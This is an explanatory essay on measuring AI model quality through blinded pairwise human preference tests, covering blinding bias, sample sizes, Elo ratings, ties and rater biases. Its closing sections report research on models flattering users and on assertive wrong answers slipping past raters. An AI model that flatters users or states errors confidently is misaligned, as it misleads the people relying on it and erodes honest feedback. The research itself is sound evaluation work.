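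A preference rate also counts every loss equally, although an employer would care a great deal about the losses that would do real harm. The experts who re-examined GPT-5's losses most often called the model's work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3% of the losses were rated catastrophic, meaning the work would do real harm, such as by giving a wrong diagnosis or advising someone to commit fraud.

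Expert grading is also slow. A single comparison took an expert more than an hour on average, so OpenAI trained a model to do the grading. This automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. However, the grader is built on GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less when it assessed capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. The grader also could not reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, and the team still recommends human experts.

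### What blinding removes

Hiding the source of each output is the one step in the procedure that deals with what raters believe before they start. Several different beliefs can affect them:

- **Expectation:** a rater who has read that the new model is better may look harder for its strengths.
- **Brand loyalty:** someone who likes a company, works for it or pays for its product may give it the benefit of the doubt.
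- **Novelty:** a new model can seem more interesting simply because it is new.
- **Resistance to change:** people who have learned how to get good results from the old model may resent having to adapt.

The first three usually help a developer's new release, and the last one hurts it. An unblinded result can therefore be too high or too low, so a reader can't correct it by subtracting a few points.

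Experiments show that people's expectations affect how they judge AI systems. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people talk to the same conversational AI after telling them different things about its motives. People who believed that it cared about them rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues falsely told some participants that an adaptive AI would support them while they solved word puzzles. Those participants expected to do better, and after finishing the puzzles they still believed they had.

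Neither experiment compared two language models, so they don't show how many points a famous name adds. Medicine has much more evidence on the size of the effect.

### How much knowledge of the source changes a judgement

Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied this question by collecting clinical trials in which one assessor knew which treatment each patient had received and another did not. Because both assessors judged the same patients, differences between hospitals, diseases or treatments could not explain a gap between their results.

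*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on trial methods, brings their findings together. All the outcomes required some judgement. On yes-or-no outcomes, the odds ratios from unblinded assessors were 0.64 times those from blinded ones (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), and a lower odds ratio makes the treatment look more effective. On rating scales, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* expresses such results as percentages, with unblinded assessment inflating the estimated effect by 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

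*Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* reports that assessors who knew the treatment were too generous to the treated patients, rather than too harsh on the others. A rater who knows which model is new might likewise be generous to it without noticing any unfairness to the old one.

Later research suggests a smaller effect. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 47 studies. Across 83 trials that allowed a comparison within the same trial, they estimated the ratio for yes-or-no outcomes at 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92). They described the overall influence of blinding as modest. They had moderate confidence in this figure and less in comparisons between separate blinded and unblinded trials, which can differ in many other ways.

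Some studies find no effect from unblinded assessors. When reviewers pooled subjective outcomes with objective ones, such as deaths, the average ratio was 1.01. This is roughly what one would expect if bias needs room for interpretation, since an assessor's hopes can hardly change a death count. That explanation doesn't fit *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, which covers 858 trials and finds a ratio of 1.01 even for subjective outcomes. However, that study compared different trials with each other, and it concerned side effects. Assessors who expect a drug to work may not have strong expectations about its side effects.

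The comparisons within trials are the better guide to model preferences, because a pairwise comparison also involves two verdicts on the same material and requires a subjective judgement. If the same distortion of the odds applied to two equally good models, a ratio of 0.86 would raise the favoured model's preference rate from 50% to 54%, and a ratio of 0.64 would raise it to 61%.

This conversion is rough, since model raters are not doctors, but it gives a sense of scale. If the raters behind GPT-4.5's 56.8% knew which model was which, their expectations alone could have produced the result. GPT-5 pro's 67.8% is harder to explain this way, because even the larger distortion would leave a blinded rate of about 57%.

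The bias is larger when people report on their own experience. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its effects by 0.56 standard deviations, more than twice the figure for outside assessors using rating scales. Someone who uses a new model for a week and then describes the experience is more like the patient than the assessor. According to the same article, no statistical method can reliably remove this kind of bias afterwards.

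### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users complained that the new model was cold and robotic. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option about a day later. An anonymous developer then built a website where users could check their expectations by comparing the two models blind. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked the better of two unlabelled answers in each, and then learned which model they had favoured.

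The developer used the version of GPT-5 that answers without reasoning at length first, and told both models to give short, unformatted answers, because otherwise it was too easy to tell them apart.

Among the people who posted their results on social media, a slight majority had preferred GPT-5. This is weak evidence about which model people liked more, because visitors chose to take the test during a public argument and then chose whether to post their results. Someone who had demanded GPT-4o's return and then picked GPT-5 eight times out of ten might have kept quiet, or might have posted the result because it was funny. VentureBeat doesn't report how many of the posted results favored each model.

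The individual results were also noisy. In ten rounds, about a third of people with no real preference would still pick one of the models at least seven times.

The precautions also limited what the test could measure. One user whom VentureBeat quotes was upset at getting a single curt sentence instead of a friendly little paragraph. An instruction to keep answers short and plain would have removed much of that difference between the models. The website could show people that they disliked GPT-5's short answers less than they had thought, but it couldn't test whether they were right to miss the longer, warmer ones. Some users who wanted emotional support or creative help still preferred GPT-4o in the blind test, so they were attached to more than its name.

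### When raters can tell anyway

The website's developer worried about formatting because a comparison is blinded only if raters can't tell which model produced each response. Regular users of a model learn its habits. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that their experts may sometimes have identified the models in GDPval, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

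Defects can be just as revealing. Before the team improved GPT-5's instructions, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and a grader who had seen a few would have had little doubt which file came from a machine. But any client would object to the squares, so hiding them would have made the model look better than it was.

This matters for Anthropic's blinded comparisons of Mythos 5's hypotheses. Anthropic's scientists are likely to know how its models write, and the company does not say what it did to disguise their writing. Medical researchers are often vague about this too. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* looked at 18 trials whose main outcome depended on an assessor's rating. All 18 reported blinding the assessors, but five did not explain how they maintained the blinding.

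An evaluator can check the blinding by asking raters, after the last comparison, to guess which model wrote each answer. If they are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked. If they are right more often, they may have recognised a model's style, or they may have correctly assumed that the better answer came from the newer model. Asking for a reason with each guess helps distinguish the two, because "it uses em dashes" suggests that the rater recognised the style, while "it solved the problem" suggests that they guessed from quality.

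Raters can also recognize a model by its speed. For short answers, the evaluator can easily prevent this by saving both and displaying them together. It is much harder to prevent when the rater works alongside an agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes on a typical task in one computer-use test, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. On GDPval tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra, 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. A rater who had used these models for a few days could probably tell them apart by how long they take.

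Agents also differ in how they interact with users. GPT-5.4 outlines a plan before starting a complex request in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask questions while it continues with the parts of a job that don't depend on the answers. An evaluator could slow the faster model down and delete the plans and questions to hide which model is which, but users care about these differences.

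Long sessions are also harder to compare because the rater learns from the first one. A rater can read two short answers to the same question with equally fresh eyes. But a rater who repeats a three-hour job with a second model already knows where the problems are and gives better directions, which favours the second model. Randomising the order balances this out over many raters, but each rater needs a day for one comparison.

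The usual compromise is to run the blinded comparison on finished products only, as GDPval does. Experts can then judge a spreadsheet fairly, but they don't learn whether the model pestered its user or ignored a correction while making it.

### What unblinded use can show

People learn some of the most important facts about a model only by using it for their own work, such as how it behaves when their instructions are vague, whether it recovers from a mistake, and how much of its output they have to check. They nearly always know which model they are using.

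Checking can cancel out much of a model's advantage. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time a professional would need to try a model once, review the result, and redo the whole task if it wasn't good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time to review its output, *w* is the share of tasks on which it beats the human, and *H* is the time a professional takes alone. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than a professional, and its *w* was 39.0%. The total is about 360 minutes, so using GPT-5 would make the professional only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, whose *w* was 12.5%, the professional would have finished sooner working alone.

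These are estimates from a simple formula, and actual use could turn out better or worse. The team points out that people would learn to write better requests and review the results faster, but the formula leaves out catastrophic mistakes that a reviewer misses. A company that tracked its staff for a few months could measure all of this directly, even if everyone knew which model they were using.

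Unblinded evidence is also more convincing when judging the result depends little on taste. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI describes a test by Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every. One of his engineers had rewritten part of a faulty app. Shipper gave the broken version to two models to see whether they would produce the same sort of rewrite. GPT-5.5 did and GPT-5.4 did not. He knew which model was which, but he could compare their work with the engineer's solution, which limited how much his hopes could affect his verdict. The same announcement quotes an engineer at NVIDIA who said that losing access to GPT-5.5 felt like having "a limb amputated". This is a sincere account of how much the engineer valued the model, but readers can't use it to separate the model's quality from the excitement of having it early.

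## How much a win rate can show

Even in a well-blinded comparison, the win rate is based on a limited number of choices, so luck affects it. How much luck matters depends on the number of judgements and on how strongly raters really prefer one model.

The true preference rate, *p*, is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the new model on a randomly chosen request, excluding ties. The preference margin is δ = p − 0.5, so a model that raters prefer 56% of the time has a margin of 0.06.

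### How many judgements a comparison needs

Suppose raters make *n* independent choices between two closely matched models. The observed rate will typically miss the true one by about 0.5/√n, the standard error, which is five percentage points for 100 judgements. By the usual 5% standard, a result counts as evidence of a preference if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. An evaluator who wants to clear that bar 90% of the time needs the true rate to be another 1.28 standard errors further out, to allow for bad luck:

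δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

Solving for *n* gives

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

| True preference rate | Margin δ | Decisive judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,575 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 29 |

The formula squares the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements needed. Detecting a preference as small as the 56.8% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.5 on creative queries would take about 570 judgements.

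Twenty-nine comparisons are enough to show that raters prefer a model with a true win rate of 80%, but too few to measure that rate precisely. If a model wins 80% of 20 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. With 50 comparisons it is 67% to 89%, and with 500 it is 76% to 83%. Anthropic's figure of about 80% for Mythos 5's hypotheses comes without a count of comparisons, so it could mean a slight preference or an overwhelming one.

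### Close contests and missed differences

Real comparisons are often close enough to need hundreds of judgements. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied the formula to votes from sources including Chatbot Arena, the fixed question set MT-Bench, the image collection Pick-a-Pic, and BigCodeArena, where people can run the code two models wrote before choosing between them.

On Chatbot Arena, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 decisive votes. Six of those pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less, and detecting the median margin among the six would take about 500 judgements. The share of pairs with margins that small was 14.2% for image comparisons and 41% (27 of 66) for code.

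The code result is surprising, since raters could see whether the programs worked. Lee suggests that people also care about how readable, efficient and well designed a program is. But the two shares are not strictly comparable, because Lee included code pairs with as few as ten decisive votes, which give only a rough estimate of the margin. The sample is also small, and six out of 34 has an interval of roughly 8% to 34%. Lee also notes that clear contests tend to attract more votes, so close ones may be more common among Arena's other pairs.

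Small studies often miss real differences of this size. If raters truly prefer a model 56% of the time, a study with 200 judgements has only about a 40% chance of a significant result. Lee argues that findings of no difference often reflect too few judgements rather than equal models. Reporting an interval makes the uncertainty visible, since a result of 52% from 200 judgements is compatible with anything from 45% to 59%.

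When a small study finds a significant difference, it tends to exaggerate the size of that difference. With 200 judgements, a win rate must be about 57% or more to be significant, so a model with a true win rate of 56% can reach significance only if the study overestimates that rate.

An evaluator can sometimes use fewer judgements by stopping as soon as the winner is clear. With an ordinary test, however, someone who checks after every vote and stops at the first significant result will too often find a "winner" between equal models. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a betting scheme. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 on each model and bets on every judgement. If a model is not really better, its stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can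 stop once either stake reaches 20. The method also favours requests that should separate the two models, and it weights the results to reflect the original mix of requests. It ranked models accurately with about 7–22% of the full number of evaluations.

Lee is more pessimistic about choosing requests, and proves that when the differences between two models are spread across many types of request, no way of distributing the judgements helps much in the worst case. The two results are compatible, because the method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues helps only when preferences vary between requests and the evaluator can predict how. Their method is also designed to identify the better model, not to estimate its win rate accurately, so it suits a leaderboard better than a claim that a model wins 80% of comparisons.

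### Judgements that repeat one another

The formula assumes that judgements are independent, which they rarely are. A rater who likes short answers will favour them in every comparison, so their twentieth vote adds less information than a new rater's first. Judgements of the same request also tend to be similar, and GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model came from only 220 tasks.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

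1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of judgements from each rater, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same rater. Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the number of independent judgements that would carry the same information.

If 10 raters make 20 judgements each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 200 judgements are worth about 69 independent ones. The interval around an 80% win rate then widens from 74–85% to 69–88%. If 100 raters made two judgements each, the 200 would be worth about 182.

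Extra judgements from the same people eventually add almost no information. With ρ = 0.1, ten raters can never provide more information than 100 independent judgements would, however many judgements they make. The limit is much lower for AI judges that rate the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between their repeated ratings, so ten ratings of an item provided less information than two independent ones would.

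Few developers publish enough to make this correction. *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's report on its model of that name, is a partial exception. A full comparison used 800 samples and about 65 raters. If the raters each judged the same number of samples and ρ were 0.1, the 800 judgements would be as informative as about 375 independent ones, which is still enough to detect a preference rate of 59%.

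Lee checked whether correlation between votes affected his Arena results and found almost no effect. But he looked only at votes on the same request, and nearly every request appeared just once for a given pair of models. His check could not detect correlation between votes by the same person or votes cast around the same time.

Votes on Arena may not be independent, because some people vote many times and some events affect many votes at once. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes and found that the most active 1% of voters had cast 22% of them. Its main estimate, of how voters' standards changed over time, had a standard error of 0.07 percentage points a month when the analysis allowed only for correlation between votes on the same pair of models. Allowing for events that affected all votes in the same week raised the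 standard error to 0.18. For that estimate, the votes carried less than a sixth of the information that the smaller standard error implied.

The models' outputs also vary somewhat at random. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, point out that the same request can have a different winner when both models answer it again. An evaluator with only one output from each model per request can't tell whether the losing model usually loses on that request or was unlucky once.

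### From win rates to ratings

Leaderboards combine the results of many pairs into one rating per model. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that developers use to train reward models. Each model has a score θ, and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

A program finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Multiplying them by 400/ln 10, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does, puts them on the scale used in chess. A preference rate *p* then corresponds to a rating gap of

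400 · log₁₀(p/(1 − p))

A 70% preference rate corresponds to an Elo gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.7/0.3), or about 147 points. A rate of 52% corresponds to about 14 points, 56% to about 42, and 80% to about 241.

Only the differences between Arena ratings are meaningful. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena fixed its scale by giving the model Mixtral 8x7B a rating of 1,114. Giving it zero instead would have shifted every rating by the same amount and left the predicted win rates unchanged.

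A long list of ranks can also hide how close the models are. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 points separated the first model on Arena from the fiftieth in early May 2026. By the formula above, the first would beat the fiftieth about 57% of the time, not 53% as the paper states. Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. This shows that first place can depend on a handful of votes, but not that random errors would often change the leader, because they searched for the most influential votes.

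The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number describes each model's strength against every opponent. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, this assumption implies that A beats C about 84% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists another assumption, that the comparisons are an unbiased sample.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition for a single set of Bradley–Terry scores to fit the win rates between models. Around any loop of models, the log odds that each model beats the next must add up to zero. Win rates can meet this condition even when raters share a consistent bias towards concise answers or familiar formats, so a good fit doesn't show that raters are responding to quality.

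Preferences can also form a cycle, which no set of scores can fit. Suppose a third of raters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same rating and predicts an even split for every pair, although raters actually split two to one. Each model's developer could also truthfully announce that 67% of raters prefer its model to one of the others.

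A cycle does not require perfectly balanced groups, which are unlikely. In a simulation in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), about 6% of possible mixes of raters produced a cycle among three options. Fitting scores to data with many cycles can give unstable or distorted rankings, according to *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026).

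More often, groups disagree about which model is better. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate Bradley–Terry rankings to Arena votes in different languages. Grok 4 was among the top five of 52 models overall but ranked last in votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. The overall ranking predicted the winner with at least 70% confidence for only about a tenth of votes.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. The team ranked models for groups with as few as 50 votes and tested each ranking on the same votes used to fit it, which makes small groups look more consistent than they are. However, rankings by language separated the models much more sharply than rankings for random groups did. Rankings also vary with the type of request. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports sharp differences in Arena rankings for mathematics and data processing.

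A single preference rate can't show how divided raters are. A rate of 60% could mean that every rater leans slightly towards the new model, or that 60% of raters always prefer it and 40% always prefer the old one. In the second case, two users in five would be unhappy with the upgrade. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of tastes among raters, and that identifying it requires raters to rank at least three outputs.

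### What to do with ties

Suppose that a new model wins 45 of 100 comparisons, ties 30 and loses 25. Its developer has four defensible percentages to choose from:

| Way of counting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave ties out | 45/70 | 64% |
| Count a tie as half a win | (45 + 15)/100 | 60% |
| Count wins or ties | (45 + 30)/100 | 75% |
| Count wins only | 45/100 | 45% |

When ties count as wins, both models can score above 50%. Here the old model wins or ties 55% of the time. The choice between the first two methods matters less but still changes the rating gap from about 102 points to 70.

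Arena counts a draw as half a win for each model, which pulls their ratings together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2025) questions whether a draw shows that two models are equally good. In three sets of Arena votes, 30–40% of comparisons were draws. Draws were about 37% more likely on very easy requests and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, while the gap between the models' ratings had little effect on how often they occurred. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results by 1–3%, even though those results included draws. Adding easy questions to a test could therefore move a win rate that counts draws as half a win towards 50%, even if neither model changes.

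Lee found the opposite pattern for closely matched models. Among his well-sampled Arena pairs, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for pairs with margins of 0.10 or less. The two studies may be counting different things, since Tang and colleagues' much higher share could include votes that both answers were bad. Lee's result fits standard statistical treatments of ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which both treat a tie as a separate outcome that is more likely when two AI models' scores are close.

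Raters who can't declare a tie have to pick a winner even when two answers seem about equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges scored the answers in each pair separately, and the average differences were only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Asked more than once to choose the better answer, the same judges often changed their choice. People may be more consistent, but without a tie option, they also have to pick winners in pairs they would have called ties.

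### Small wins and large losses

A pairwise comparison records which output was better, but not by how much. Suppose experts score two models' answers to 100 requests, and the new model wins 70 requests by 1 point each and loses 30 by 5 points each. Its win rate is 70%, equivalent to an Elo lead of about 147 points. But it gained 70 points on the experts' scale and lost 150, so its answers score 0.8 points lower on average.

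A high rating can reflect a tiny improvement that raters notice every time. A model that differed from its predecessor only by correcting one obvious spelling mistake in each answer might win nearly every comparison.

Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, tested how rare, serious failures affect different measures. They added long strings of random text to 5% of the outputs from a set of text-generation systems. The damaged systems fell to near the bottom on two measures of how far an output was from the correct text, but their positions in a Bradley–Terry ranking hardly moved. The comparisons were automatic, but the arithmetic would be the same if people made them, because a ruined answer counts as one loss however bad it is.

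Occasional bad answers barely affect a ranking based on win rates, and whether that is a fault depends on the use. Such a ranking may be the better guide for someone brainstorming titles, who can ignore one useless answer in twenty, but a hospital could not ignore one dangerous answer in twenty.

Evaluators can ask raters how much better one answer is than the other. Cohere's raters could say that an answer was "much better" or "slightly better", but the company merged the two when it calculated win rates. It reports that using the full five-point scale did not change how its models ranked. That is some evidence that the size of the differences didn't matter in those comparisons, although a five-point scale limits how heavily a disastrous answer can count.

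*Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that a form of win rate is the only measure that respects both the preferences in pairwise data and how often each request occurs. This is a good reason to summarise pairwise choices with a win rate. But pairwise choices don't record the size of the failures, so someone who needs to know that would need scores for each answer or a separate count of serious errors.

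### Beating a predecessor

A preference rate is relative to its baseline, even after a long run of wins. If five releases in a row each beat the previous one 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the last would beat the original almost 99% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often either release's answers are good enough to use.

The votes in Chen and colleagues' data show that these two questions can have very different answers. Arena's voters could choose a winner, call a tie or reject both answers as bad. The models on the site improved so much between May 2023 and August 2024 that an average model from the end of the period would be expected to score about 78% against one from the start. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons at the start and 20.6% at the end.

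Chen and colleagues conclude that people became harder to please as AI improved. They followed pairs of models that had not changed and found that the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. To test whether people had started asking harder questions, they adjusted for the type and difficulty of the request, and the rise was similar. It also appeared when they followed the same voters over time. The data did not include the text of the requests, so the adjustment may have missed some changes in what people asked.

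In 2024, voters rejected more and more of the answers in these pairs, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, so its win rate would have looked equally good throughout.

Asking raters whether an answer is acceptable therefore adds information, but their standards can shift between releases. Chen and colleagues suggest having people judge some unchanged models in the same period. When they used other models' results to correct for the shift, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. A developer could similarly include an old model in each new study and report how often raters found each model's answers good enough to use.

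## Why raters can prefer the worse answer

Collecting more judgements makes a preference rate more precise, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most raters make. If 60% of raters would pick a wrong answer over a right one because the wrong one is longer, then after 10,000 judgements the wrong answer will still be preferred about 60% of the time. Blinding doesn't help either, because raters can see how long an answer is without knowing which model wrote it.

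"Worse" here means worse by a standard that the raters would accept if they knew all the facts, such as whether an answer is true or a program works.

### Length and formatting

In 2024, people wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini did so well on Chatbot Arena, while Claude models that seemed better in everyday use ranked low. LMSYS, in *Does style matter?* (2024), put part of this down to style. The group, which ran the site, added the style of each answer to the Bradley–Terry formula behind the ratings:

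P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The θs are the models' scores, as before. Each *z* measures how far the two answers differ on one feature: length, or the number of headers, lists or bold phrases. LMSYS used the relative difference, (a − b)/(a + b), so a 20-token gap counts far more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens than between answers of 520 and 500. It then put the four features on a common scale. In this adjustment, called style control, a program estimates the θs and γs together, so each γ measures how strongly a feature sways votes, and the θs become ratings with style held equal.

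Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival from an equally good model would win about 56% of the time. That is roughly the preference rate OpenAI reported for GPT-4.5 on creative queries.

The rankings moved unevenly:

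| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini fell twelve places, but five models had shared sixth place, so a modest change in rating could move a model many places. The leader stayed first. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting adjustment than from the length adjustment, even though length had the larger coefficient, presumably because its answers differed from its rivals' more in their plain layout than in their length.

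The coefficients also depend on which features the formula includes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Because longer answers tend to contain more lists, much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for length.

Arena later extended the adjustment to cover emoji and emotional tone (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*), because newer models on the site seemed more expressive than older ones. Any list of style features will be incomplete, and a developer that trains on votes may find a style that voters like before anyone thinks to measure it.

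### Confident tone

Confidence is harder to measure than the number of headers, and it can do more harm because it affects whether raters notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added a hidden instruction about tone. One instruction was to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar.

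Crowdworkers then marked each output for several kinds of error. To estimate the actual number of mistakes, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs for each kind of error. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
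| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious text, about a fifth in ordinary text, and less than a tenth in assertive text. The assertive outputs were not clearly less accurate than the ordinary ones. The experiment had five versions of the instructions, so the researchers probably checked about 60 outputs of each, and the gap between the two error rates, 20.3% and 24.6%, comes to two or three outputs. The number of errors crowdworkers noticed differed much more.

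The researchers had designed the experiment, so they were not neutral judges, and they describe their checks only as a useful estimate. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) likewise reports that asking a model for one stylistic feature changes others.

Raters' overall impressions also affected how they judged errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an output that answered a different request. The mismatch did not make its facts less accurate, but the crowdworkers marked it down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance. Raters seem to find more faults in an answer they have already judged bad. If they also find fewer in an answer they have judged good, that could explain why they are lenient about errors in confident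 answers.

In a separate part of the study, one group rated the outputs for overall quality and another rated them for assertiveness. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may not have caused the high ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. But in an earlier experiment, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. Raters could therefore prefer an assertive wrong answer to an honest "I'm not sure".

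### Agreement and flattery

Raters may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 15,000 pairwise comparisons by Anthropic's crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the probability that raters preferred a response, with the other features equal.

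No single feature changed the probability that raters preferred a response by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful responses, so the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong. In a separate test of that case, people usually chose the truthful answer but sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake.

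However, agreement is often the right response, so a measure that counts all agreement as sycophancy will overstate the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge how far each response validated the user and whether the user's claim warranted it. The grader matched human labels about 92% of the time. The researchers applied it to three collections of human comparisons from Anthropic, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

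| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, excluding pairs in which both responses were equally agreeable. The effect was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim.

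In a worrying exception on Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable response came out ahead by 23.4 percentage points when users made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader judged invalid. In Community Alignment, it fell behind by 2.3 points. A subset like this could contain little more than 100 comparisons, in which case chance could move Arena's figure by about 13 points either way, still leaving it well above zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' role matters. Arena voters choose between answers to their own messages, so they are the ones being flattered, whereas the Community Alignment task may encourage raters to think about values more explicitly.

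Raters' liking for agreement may not be the main reason models flatter people. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of their later scores. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Much of the sycophancy came from earlier stages, in which the models learned from ordinary text and example answers. A model's flattery is therefore weak evidence of what its raters wanted, and finding out how people respond to flattery requires showing it to them.

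*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Some participants read an AI reply that approved of the writer's behaviour, and others read one that agreed with the forum users. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds.

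| Effect of the approving reply | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

People still rated the approving replies 9–15% higher for quality. In the live chat and the first of the other two experiments, they were also 13% more willing to use the model again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving one.

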